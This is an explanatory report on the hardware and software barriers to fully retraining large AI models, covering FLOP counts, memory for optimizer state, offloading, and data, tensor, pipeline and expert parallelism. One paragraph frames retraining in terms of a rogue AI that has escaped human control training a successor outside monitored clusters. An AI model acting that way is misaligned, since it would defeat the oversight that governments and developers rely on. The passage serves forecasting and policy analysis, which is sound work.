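# Hardware and software barriers to retraining large AI models

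## What retraining a large model takes

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts its training data well. For the largest models, this calculation occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Retraining a model in full takes a similar amount of computation. A handful of companies have the machines to do this at the largest scale. How close others could come with rented chips or ordinary computers affects who can build powerful AI systems and how easily governments can keep track of them.

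### One training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters. A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the parameters are the numbers it multiplies by. Its data come as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually followed. The loss is a single number that measures the error. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the same operations and calculate, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The results form the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. The update then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers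 the loss. Most training runs also store running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, to smooth the updates.

DeepSeek-V3, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a convenient example because its developers published so much about it. They trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, gives a batch size of 63 million tokens, which works out to about 235,000 updates. Each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so more chips can shorten an update but cannot start it before the previous one has finished.

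### Pre-training and the stages after it

Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, teaches the model to predict a very large body of text. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) used in training, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and everything else took 5,000.

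The last 5,000 chip-hours went to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on a much smaller scale, to change what it does, for instance by using examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Together, the two took under 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. That share is a poor guide to newer models, because developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning. The chip time for reinforcement learning is also harder to predict, because memory speed, more than arithmetic speed, limits how fast a model can generate attempts.

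Full retraining here means updating all of a model's parameters at a scale comparable to the original run. People often call a model "retrained" when someone has only fine-tuned it. For DeepSeek-V3, full retraining would be several hundred times as large a job as fine-tuning.

### Accelerators, nodes and clusters

Graphics chips turned out to suit this work because they do many simple calculations at once. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, and many descend from graphics chips. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators joined by very fast links. A cluster is many nodes in one place, connected by a dedicated network so they can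 work on a single job.

Commodity hardware means computers and network links sold to the general public, such as gaming graphics cards and home broadband. A gaming card lags behind a data-centre accelerator more in memory and in the speed of its links to other chips than in arithmetic speed. Epoch AI puts the typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits per second.

Rented hardware means data-centre accelerators rented from a cloud company, by the hour or under contract. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. They differ from a small customer in how many chips they can rent on one network.

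### Counting the arithmetic

The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP, twice as many, because at every layer the chips must calculate how the loss depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. The second calculation is needed to work out the corrections to earlier layers. Updating the parameters adds a negligible amount. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

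The word "active" matters for DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model: it consists partly of many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every token had used every parameter, the total would have been 18 times larger. The design reduces the arithmetic, but the cluster still has to store all 671 billion parameters.

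Converting a training run's FLOP into time requires the chip's peak speed and the run's utilisation (MFU), which is the share of that peak it turns into useful work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The peak is half that, about 990 trillion, on 16-bit numbers, which are commonly used for training. No run sustains the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

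At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 396 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would take 2.3 million chip-hours, which is 47 days on 2,048 chips or about 33 years on one eight-chip node.

The estimate is close to the real run. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that many chips, which implies a utilisation of 35% against the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation against the 8-bit peak was 17%, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without the number format.

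### The largest runs and sites in late 2026

DeepSeek-V3 is small by current standards. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary, Grok 4 from xAI (now SpaceXAI), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. According to the same summary, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably used more than Grok 4. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the New York Times put it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

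Training a very capable model can take less compute than the record run used. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply there pointed out that "most" leaves open whether the biggest Claude models used more.

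Data centres have grown along with training runs. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a different measure and puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but that still equals about 78,000 H100s, dozens of times what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

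The figures for every run in the table are based on an assumed 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, represents the small end of the range.

| Run | FLOP | H100-hours | One eight-chip node | 2,048 chips | All of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 42,000 | 7 months | 21 hours | 2 minutes |
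| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 33 years | 47 days | 2 hours |
| Upper figure for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 70 million | 1,000 years | 4 years | 3 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | 5,000 years | 20 years | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10²⁷ | 700 million | 10,000 years | 39 years | 26 days |

These times come from simple division, and the last column is unrealistic for the smaller runs, since no one could usefully spread them over a million chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Doing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours would require running the chips at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is high, or 29% of their 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. Either the run relied on 8-bit arithmetic or one of the estimates is off. Both estimates rest largely on public statements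 from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague.

A site of this size rarely works on one run alone. Colossus 2 was training Grok 5 in May 2026 while its owner also rented capacity to Anthropic, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Developers also use chips for more than final training runs. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving its products, Epoch AI estimates, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments. DeepSeek's published total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Someone repeating a known recipe could skip much of that work, which makes retraining a model cheaper than developing it the first time.

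### Why runs last months and not years

A developer short of chips could in principle run them for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have already grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But it calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and it expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027.

The reason is that a long run ties the developer to old chips and old methods. Suppose the aim is the best possible model by a fixed date. Epoch's median estimates are that better algorithms make computing go 3 times further each year, and that better hardware gives 1.35 times as much per dollar. Together that is a factor of about 4.05. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with the technology of that time, so what it achieves is proportional to

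L × 4.05^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). A two-year run would achieve less than half as much. Epoch's range for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The calculation assumes smooth progress and a recipe that stays fixed once the run begins.

A similar calculation applies to someone with a single node and no deadline. Extra time is a weak substitute for more chips when waiting for better algorithms would be faster than starting now. Training DeepSeek-V3 on one node would take 33 years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the improvements were public, an owner who left the node idle for three years would then need only about 1.2 years to train an equally good model.

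### What any such run needs

A rogue training run is the training of a powerful model by an AI acting without authorisation, or by people acting outside the rules that apply to them. Forecasters ask about it because copying a model is much easier than training one. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 occupies 671 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, but having a copy doesn't give anyone the cluster needed to train a model. How a scenario in which an AI escapes human control unfolds depends heavily on whether the AI could train a stronger successor or would be stuck with the parameters it had. Governments are also interested because, as Epoch AI notes, many proposals for monitoring AI rely on frontier training staying in a few large and visible places. backslashN took Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure as a sign that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough.

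Retraining takes the same computation whether a company, a government or a rogue AI does it, and it requires memory and fast links between chips as well as enough chips. The parameters of DeepSeek-V3, with their gradients and optimizer state, take up several terabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model must be split across many chips. Those chips need fast links because the whole cluster must do its calculations and combine the results for every update, and making 235,000 updates in 47 days means finishing one every 17 seconds.

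The run adds up to about 263 years of work for a single chip, so a fault that strikes a given chip once in 50 years would still occur about five times. How much of the hardware's speed the run can use depends on software. At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the 47 days would become 94. DeepSeek reached its own figure by writing custom code to schedule the work and move data between nodes.

Retraining also requires access to the machines. At the H100's launch price, 2,048 cost about $70 million, not counting servers, networking or buildings. They would draw about 2.6 megawatts, including cooling, based on Epoch's figures for Grok 4. A customer who rents instead still has to find a provider with 2,048 accelerators free on one network for seven weeks.

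## Why the model does not fit on a few chips

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32. A chip works at full speed only on data in its own memory, and training requires storing far more than the model's parameters.

### What fills the memory

Training usually uses mixed precision, in which the chips do most of their arithmetic on a 16-bit copy of each parameter, which takes 2 bytes. The gradient takes another 2 bytes per parameter, or 4 if the developer stores it in 32-bit numbers for accuracy.

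The optimizer state is larger. Adam, the most common method for turning gradients into updates, keeps two running averages for every parameter. The average of its recent gradients smooths the direction of the update, and the average of their squares sets its size. At 32 bits each, they take 8 bytes. Mixed-precision training usually adds a 32-bit master copy of the parameter, which takes another 4 bytes. The common 16-bit format holds only two or three significant digits, so without the master copy, an update that changed a parameter by a thousandth of its value would be lost to rounding. Altogether, training stores 16 or 18 bytes per parameter.

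Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, also take up memory because the backward pass needs the inputs to each operation. This memory grows with the number of layers, the width of the model and the number of tokens processed at once. Activations take up 68 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model reading a single text of 16,000 tokens, according to *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), optimizer state takes a large share of the memory when batches are small, while activations can take nearly all of it when batches are large.

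NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) adds up the memory for Llama-405B, a Meta model that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. The chip counts here are those figures divided by 80 GB and 32 GB per chip.

| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Llama-405B | H100s | 32 GB gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 810 GB | 10 | 25 |
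| Gradients | 4 | 1,620 GB | 20 | 51 |
| Optimizer state | 12 | 4,860 GB | 61 | 152 |
| Activations (8,000-token text) | – | 5,575 GB | 70 | 174 |
| Total | 18, plus activations | 12,865 GB | 161 | 402 |

So the run would fill about 161 H100s or 402 gaming cards before speed comes into it.

The activation figure is the least certain of the four. It assumes that the chips keep every intermediate result, apparently including the attention scores, which measure how relevant each token is to every other. One 16-bit copy of those scores, across Llama-405B's 126 layers and 128 sets of scores per layer, would take 2.2 terabytes. Modern code avoids storing them. *BitSparse* (2026) notes that the calculation grows with the square of the text's length, but peak memory need only grow in proportion to the length. The other 7,290 GB depend only on the number of parameters and would fill 92 H100s or 228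 gaming cards by themselves.

Running Llama-405B takes much less memory than training it. Without a backward pass, the chips can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, and they don't have to store gradients or running averages. The 16-bit parameters take up 810 GB, which requires 11 H100s. Rounded to 8 bits, they take up 405 GB and fit on one eight-chip node, with room left for the text being processed.

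### Why mixture-of-experts models need more

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but not memory. NVIDIA puts DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, including a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts more than one token ahead. At 18 bytes per parameter, the parameters, gradients and optimizer state come to 12.3 terabytes, which takes 155 H100s to hold. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, the number DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, would need about the same arithmetic, but its parameters, gradients and optimizer state would fit on nine H100s.

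The experts that one token does not use cannot be left out, because other tokens use them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of its mixture-of-experts layers and sends each token to eight of them. In a batch of 63 million tokens, the average expert receives about 2 million. Each expert needs a gradient and an update, so it also needs its own running averages.

Running such a model on a few chips is easier than retraining it. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) describes systems that keep most experts in the computer's main memory and copy them to the GPU when they are needed to process a token.

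According to NVIDIA, training DeepSeek-V3 across 256 GPUs takes 199.5 GB of memory per GPU, two and a half times what an H100 holds. Parameters and gradients take 36.4 GB, the master copy and running averages 32.1 GB, and activations 131 GB. Engineers can reduce this requirement in several ways.

### Sharding and recomputation

The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and its optimizer state. Sharding gives each chip a slice instead. When the run reaches a layer, the chips send one another their slices, assemble the layer, use it and discard the borrowed parts. Llama-405B's 7,290 GB of states, spread over 1,024 chips, come to about 7 GB per chip. Sharding removes duplicates, but the chips must still hold one full copy between them, so it helps only someone who already has many chips. It also adds traffic between chips. Luo and colleagues cite an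 earlier finding that DeepSpeed, a widely used training system, spent about 70% of its time on communication when running on gaming cards.

Recomputation reduces the memory needed for activations. The chips save only the input to each layer and, during the backward pass, run the layer forward again to recover the rest. The saved inputs take up 2 bytes × tokens × model width per layer. For Llama-405B and a text of 8,000 tokens, that is about 34 GB instead of 5,575 GB, plus the full activations of the layer the chips are working on.

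A second forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, which increases the computation by a third. Developers can reduce the extra computation by recomputing only the results that take up a lot of memory but need little computation to produce. NVIDIA saves 42.4 GB per chip on DeepSeek-V3 this way, and says that recomputing selected operations adds less than 5% to the computation.

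### Ordinary memory and disk

A server also has ordinary memory, attached to its main processor (the CPU), and disks. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun et al., 2026) compares these with the GPU's own memory in a machine with an H200, a later version of the H100. The GPU's memory holds 141 GB, transfers 4,800 GB a second and costs about $20 per gigabyte. Ordinary memory holds 2,000 to 4,000 GB, transfers about 200 GB a second and costs $5 to $12 per gigabyte. Disks hold over 10,000 GB and cost about 10 cents per gigabyte, but transfer only 5 to 14 GB a second.

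Offloading moves data into these cheaper stores. *MegaTrain* keeps the parameters and optimizer state in ordinary memory, and the GPU holds only the layers it is working on. While the GPU computes one layer, the system copies in the next. It also copies gradients back to ordinary memory, and the CPU runs the Adam update, which involves little arithmetic but a lot of data.

The GPU stays busy as long as each layer's calculation takes at least as long as copying the next layer. Large batches make this easier because processing more tokens lengthens the calculation but not the copying. When Yuan and colleagues switched off the overlap between copying and calculating, speed fell by 31%.

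GPUs in one machine share its ordinary memory, so adding more can slow each one's copying. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a copying speed of 15.6 GB a second for one GPU working alone and 8.7 GB a second each for two copying at once. By cutting duplicate transfers, they still reached 1.8 to 2.0 quadrillion operations a second on four H100s. This is 45% to 50% of the chips' 16-bit peak, so offloading need not waste much of a GPU's speed.

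Using disk slows training more. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, found that moving activations and optimizer state to disk cut the use of ordinary memory by 60% to 80% but slowed training by 30% to 50%.

### Smaller numbers and leaner optimizers

Storing a value in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size, and 4 bits halves it again, but this only works for values that tolerate the rounding. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA finds that 8-bit training removes about 16 GB of the 131 GB of activations, or 12%, because many of the other activations need more precision or are not stored anyway. The master copy of the weights usually stays at 32 bits.

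Low precision often increases training speed more than it reduces memory use. *Quartet II* (2026) tested 4-bit training on a single RTX 5090 and raised throughput from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens a second. The card's 32 GB of memory still limited the test to a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

Shrinking the optimizer state saves more memory. NVIDIA stores Adam's two averages in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each update, which saves 10 to 12 GB per chip on DeepSeek-V3 with little effect on training. Other optimizers store less, such as Muon, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. For a 7-billion-parameter model with everything in 16 bits, *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) calculates that parameters and optimizer state take 40.4 GB with Adam, 27.0 GB with Muon and 13.7 GB with SCALE, the method it proposes, which needs barely more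 memory than the parameters alone.

Training can also avoid storing the full gradient. *BitSparse* describes training with Muon at 4 bytes per parameter by applying each part of the gradient as soon as the chips have calculated it. At that size, Llama-405B's states would shrink from 7,290 GB to 1,620 GB, which would take 21 H100s to hold. However, this gives up the 32-bit master copy, and the methods that use the least memory have had little testing on large models. *AdamPM* (2026), which pools Adam's second average across groups of parameters, matched well-tuned Adam in pre-training, but on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

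For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA saves a further 26.3 GB per chip, with no trade-off, by reordering one multiplication inside the experts, and 15 to 20 GB by moving optimizer state to ordinary memory between updates. If these and the earlier savings added up in full, memory use would fall from 199.5 GB per chip to about 83 GB, slightly more than an H100 holds. Moving some activations to ordinary memory as well would make the rest fit, but this arrangement already uses 256 chips.

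### Large models on one machine

With offloading, researchers have updated every parameter of large models on as little as one GPU. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. They count at least 12 bytes per parameter, without a separate master copy, or 1.44 terabytes for the largest model. Yang and Wen fine-tuned a 123-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. Luo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on eight of those cards, in a server that rents for $2.32 an hour but needs at least 652 GB of ordinary memory.

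The largest model here with a published speed is a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, of which each token uses 10 billion. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained it on four H100s with about 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory (*OOM*, 2026). The table shows how long this model and others would take to process DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. The speeds for the 72-billion-parameter model are estimated from the reported operations per second.

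| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time for 14.8 trillion tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | One RTX 3090 | 341 | 1,400 years | Yuan and colleagues |
| 72 billion | Four RTX 4090s | about 550 | 850 years | Yang and colleagues, *SlideDP* |
| 72 billion | Four H100s | about 4,200 | 110 years | Yang and colleagues, *SlideDP* |
| 35 billion, mixture-of-experts | Four RTX 4090s | 11,600 | 40 years | Yang and colleagues, *OOM* |
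| 35 billion, mixture-of-experts | Four H100s | 47,000 | 10 years | Yang and colleagues, *OOM* |
| 122 billion, mixture-of-experts | Four H100s | 10,900 | 43 years | Yang and colleagues, *OOM* |

Less data would shorten these times in proportion. Most of these systems are meant for fine-tuning, and they are fast enough for that. At 10,900 tokens a second, a fine-tuning job of 100 million tokens takes two and a half hours. Even the 72-billion-parameter model on four gaming cards would finish it in about two days. Yang and colleagues compared the results of *OOM* with those of a standard system on runs of up to 16.8 million tokens and found almost no difference. Those runs used about a millionth as much data as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

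Yuan and colleagues suggest that adding disks could bring "trillion-parameter training within reach of everyday systems". That is plausible for fine-tuning, which they say needs little enough computation for a single node. It doesn't follow for pre-training, because none of the remedies for limited memory reduces the number of operations, and recomputation increases it.

Small models can be pre-trained entirely on consumer hardware. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports pre-training a model with about 2 billion parameters on a cluster of RTX 5090s for under $5,090. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training states take up about 32 GB, which is the memory capacity of one card.

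Even with slow disks, the main obstacle to retraining Llama-405B on eight H100s would be arithmetic. Reading and rewriting the model's 4,860 GB of optimizer state at 14 GB a second would take about 12 minutes per update. The arithmetic for each update, with a batch of 63 million tokens, would take about 13 hours at 40% utilisation. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the arithmetic would take about 360 years, or 480 with full recomputation.

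## How the work is divided among chips

Adding chips gives a run more memory and arithmetic speed, but the chips have to exchange data. Engineers can divide a run in five ways: by data, within layers, between layers, along the text and by expert. These methods differ in how much data the chips send and whether they can keep calculating while they send it. The formulas below count individual numbers, which usually take two bytes each.

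### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each replica, a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients so that they all make the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, a collective operation, meaning that every chip in the group must take part before any can go on. In the first of two rounds, the chips add up their gradients so that each holds the total for one slice of the parameters. In the second, they pass the totals around. If each chip holds P parameters and there are D replicas, each chip sends

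2 × P × (D − 1)/D numbers per update

Most of this traffic need not add to the training time, because the backward pass produces the last layers' gradients first, and the chips can send those while they calculate the rest.

Sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the model, needs more traffic. To save memory, chips usually process their share of the batch in smaller portions called microbatches. For each one, they gather the parameters for the forward pass, gather them again for the backward pass and then add up the gradients. That makes three rounds:

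3 × P × (D − 1)/D numbers per microbatch

Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that this is 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism when each update uses one microbatch. With ten microbatches, it is 15 times.

Chips can fetch a layer's parameters before they need them, so they wait only if the transfer takes longer than the calculation. In the forward pass, each parameter takes two bytes to fetch and 2 FLOP per token to use. The calculation therefore covers the transfer when

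tokens per chip ≥ chip speed (FLOP per second) ÷ link speed (bytes per second)

The threshold is about 7,900 tokens for an H100 doing 396 trillion operations a second with a link between nodes that carries 50 GB a second. Engineers often avoid the problem by sharding the model only within a small group of chips, so that each group holds a full copy. Arcee, an American AI company, combined this arrangement with expert parallelism on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

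### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Each chip holds a slice of every matrix and calculates part of the output, and an all-reduce adds the parts together. A standard layer has two blocks, one for attention and one that processes each token separately. Each block needs an all-reduce in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. If T tokens pass through a group of t chips and the model represents each token with h numbers (its width), each chip sends

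8 × T × h × (t − 1)/t numbers per layer

The chips usually have to wait for each exchange to finish because the next operation needs the result. For Llama-405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, eight chips working on a text of 8,192 tokens would each send about 237 GB. The arithmetic would take about 6.3 seconds. If the eight chips were in different nodes, with links carrying 50 GB a second, the exchanges would add 4.7 seconds. Links inside a node are roughly ten times faster and would cut that to about half a second.

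Larger groups make the problem worse. With a fixed number of tokens per chip, each chip's traffic grows in proportion to t − 1, while its slices of the matrices get thinner. Engineers therefore rarely extend tensor parallelism beyond the chips that share the fastest links.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Only the output of a stage's last layer moves on, so a chip sends

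T × h numbers per microbatch in the forward pass

and the same amount in the backward pass. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a width of 7,168, this comes to 59 MB each way, little enough for ordinary links between nodes.

The main cost is idle time. At the start of each update, the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch has passed through all the others. At the end, stages run out of work one after another. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, give the idle time for the most common schedule:

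idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1)/(v × m)

Here p is the number of stages, m is the number of microbatches in each update, and v is the number of separate blocks of layers on each chip. In the simplest arrangement, where v is 1, chips running 16 stages and 16 microbatches would be idle for almost as long as they worked. With 192 microbatches, idle time would be 8% of working time. Giving each chip several smaller blocks of layers reduces idle time further but increases the number of transfers.

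Pipelining reduces the number of layers each chip stores, but it also increases the activations that the early stages must hold. The first stage starts several microbatches before the gradients for the first one return. Dash and Wang (2026) calculate in *Piper* that in a pipeline of p stages, the first stage must keep the activations of up to p microbatches at once, while the last stage keeps those of only one.

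### Context parallelism

Context parallelism divides a long text among chips. Most operations treat each token separately and need no exchange. Attention does need one, because it compares each token with the others using numbers called keys and values. If c chips share a text of S tokens, and each token has w key and value numbers per layer, each chip receives about

S × w × (c − 1)/c numbers per layer in the forward pass

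and roughly twice that in the backward pass. Chips can work on one part of the text while the next arrives, so longer texts give them more calculation to hide the transfers behind. NVIDIA recommends context parallelism for texts of at least 8,000 tokens and finds that it usually costs more than it gains below 4,000.

Long texts still tend to lower utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in ordinary pre-training on B300s, 13.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on texts of 512,000. Part of that fall occurs because the figures don't count the work of comparing tokens with one another, which was only about 2% of the total in pre-training but takes a larger share as texts get longer.

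### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send every token to the chips that hold its chosen experts, then send the results back. In one of these exchanges, according to NVIDIA, each chip sends about

T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP numbers

T is the number of tokens on the chip, K is the number of experts that process each token, h is the model's width, and EP is the number of chips that share the experts. The final fraction is the share of experts on other chips. Returning the results doubles the traffic, and the backward pass repeats both exchanges, so each layer needs four exchanges per microbatch.

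If DeepSeek-V3 is trained on 64 chips with 4,096 tokens on each, and each token is a list of 7,168 numbers sent to eight experts, then each chip sends 231 million numbers, or 462 MB, in one exchange. Four exchanges in each of 58 layers come to 107 GB, which takes 2.1 seconds to send at 50 GB a second. An H100 needs about 2.3 seconds to do the arithmetic for the same tokens, so communication would take nearly half of the total time if it did not overlap with the arithmetic. This fits NVIDIA's finding that unoptimised exchange can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when the experts span several nodes.

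The volume of traffic hardly depends on how many chips share the experts, because each token goes to at most K chips. The important factor is whether the traffic leaves the fast links. NVIDIA timed one exchange on H100s, whose fast links connect groups of eight chips, and on GB200s, whose fast links connect groups of 72. The volumes in the table come from the formula.

| Chips sharing the experts | Sent per chip | Time on H100s | Time on GB200s |
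|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 411 MB | 1.3 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 16 | 440 MB | 5.8 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 32 | 455 MB | 8.1 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 64 | 462 MB | 9.2 ms | 0.9 ms |

Going from eight H100s to 16 increases the traffic by 7% but makes the exchange more than four times slower.

Software can avoid much of this delay. On H100s, NVIDIA reduced the exchanges to 30–40% of training time with better communication code. It then cut the chips' waiting time to under 5% by handling one microbatch's exchange during another's calculation. Overlapping the two needs extra memory and reserves part of each chip for communication, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient.

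Uneven demand for experts causes further waiting. A chip that holds popular experts receives more tokens, and the others have to wait for it. NVIDIA's speed benchmarks avoid this by forcing an even distribution, so a real run may be slower. Dash and Wang propose moving experts between chips during training to even out the load, which takes less than 5% of training time.

### Combining the methods

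No single method is enough for a very large model. With data parallelism alone, every chip would have to hold the whole model. Tensor parallelism slows down outside a node, a pipeline cannot have more stages than the model has layers, and expert parallelism does nothing for the attention blocks. Large runs therefore combine several:

number of chips = tensor × context × pipeline × data

Expert parallelism does not need extra chips. The chips that act as data-parallel replicas for the attention blocks can share the experts among themselves.

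NVIDIA advises keeping tensor and expert parallelism among chips joined by the fastest links and using pipeline stages to spread the model across nodes. Data parallelism, whose traffic is the easiest to overlap with computation, then replicates the whole arrangement. An operator without fast links would have to rely mainly on pipeline and data parallelism.

Dash and Wang tested this approach on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its network is faster within small groups of chips than between them. X-MoE, an earlier training system, spread each layer's experts over many chips and reached about 5% utilisation on a 545-billion-parameter model. *Piper* uses pipeline stages to keep each layer's experts on a few neighbouring chips. It achieved 2 to 3.5 times X-MoE's utilisation, and reached about 20% utilisation on models with over a trillion parameters.

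### The layout of A.X K1

A.X K1 is a 519-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 33 billion parameters per token. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, describes the model's training in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The run started on 1,024 H200s in a managed cloud and grew to 1,536 after several days.

SK Telecom split the model's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages and divided each layer's 192 experts among eight chips. One copy of all the experts took 16 × 8 = 128 chips, and the full cluster held 12 copies. The H200 had enough memory to make tensor parallelism unnecessary. The company used context parallelism only for longer texts, with four chips per text at 16,000 tokens and eight at 32,000.

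In the main stage of training, each update on the full cluster covered 18,432 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or about 75 million tokens. The formulas above give the approximate traffic per chip, with four bytes for each gradient passed between copies and two bytes for everything else.

| Traffic | Sent per chip per update | Time at 50 GB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients between the 12 copies | 30 GB | 0.6 seconds |
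| Data between pipeline stages | 23 GB | 0.5 seconds |
| Tokens to and from experts | 1,200 GB | 24 seconds |

At the speed SK Telecom eventually reached, an update would take about 32 seconds. Pipeline and data traffic could easily travel between nodes in that time, but expert traffic would take up most of it.

SK Telecom's tests show the same pattern. On 64 nodes, an early layout with eight pipeline stages shared the experts among 32 chips and reached 95 trillion operations a second per chip. Using 16 stages and sharing the experts among eight chips raised this to 261 trillion. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and merging some operations raised it to 302 trillion, which is 31% of the H200's 16-bit peak or 15% of its 8-bit peak. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar peak utilisation of about 31% on older A100 chips, with two pipeline stages and the experts shared among the four chips of a node.

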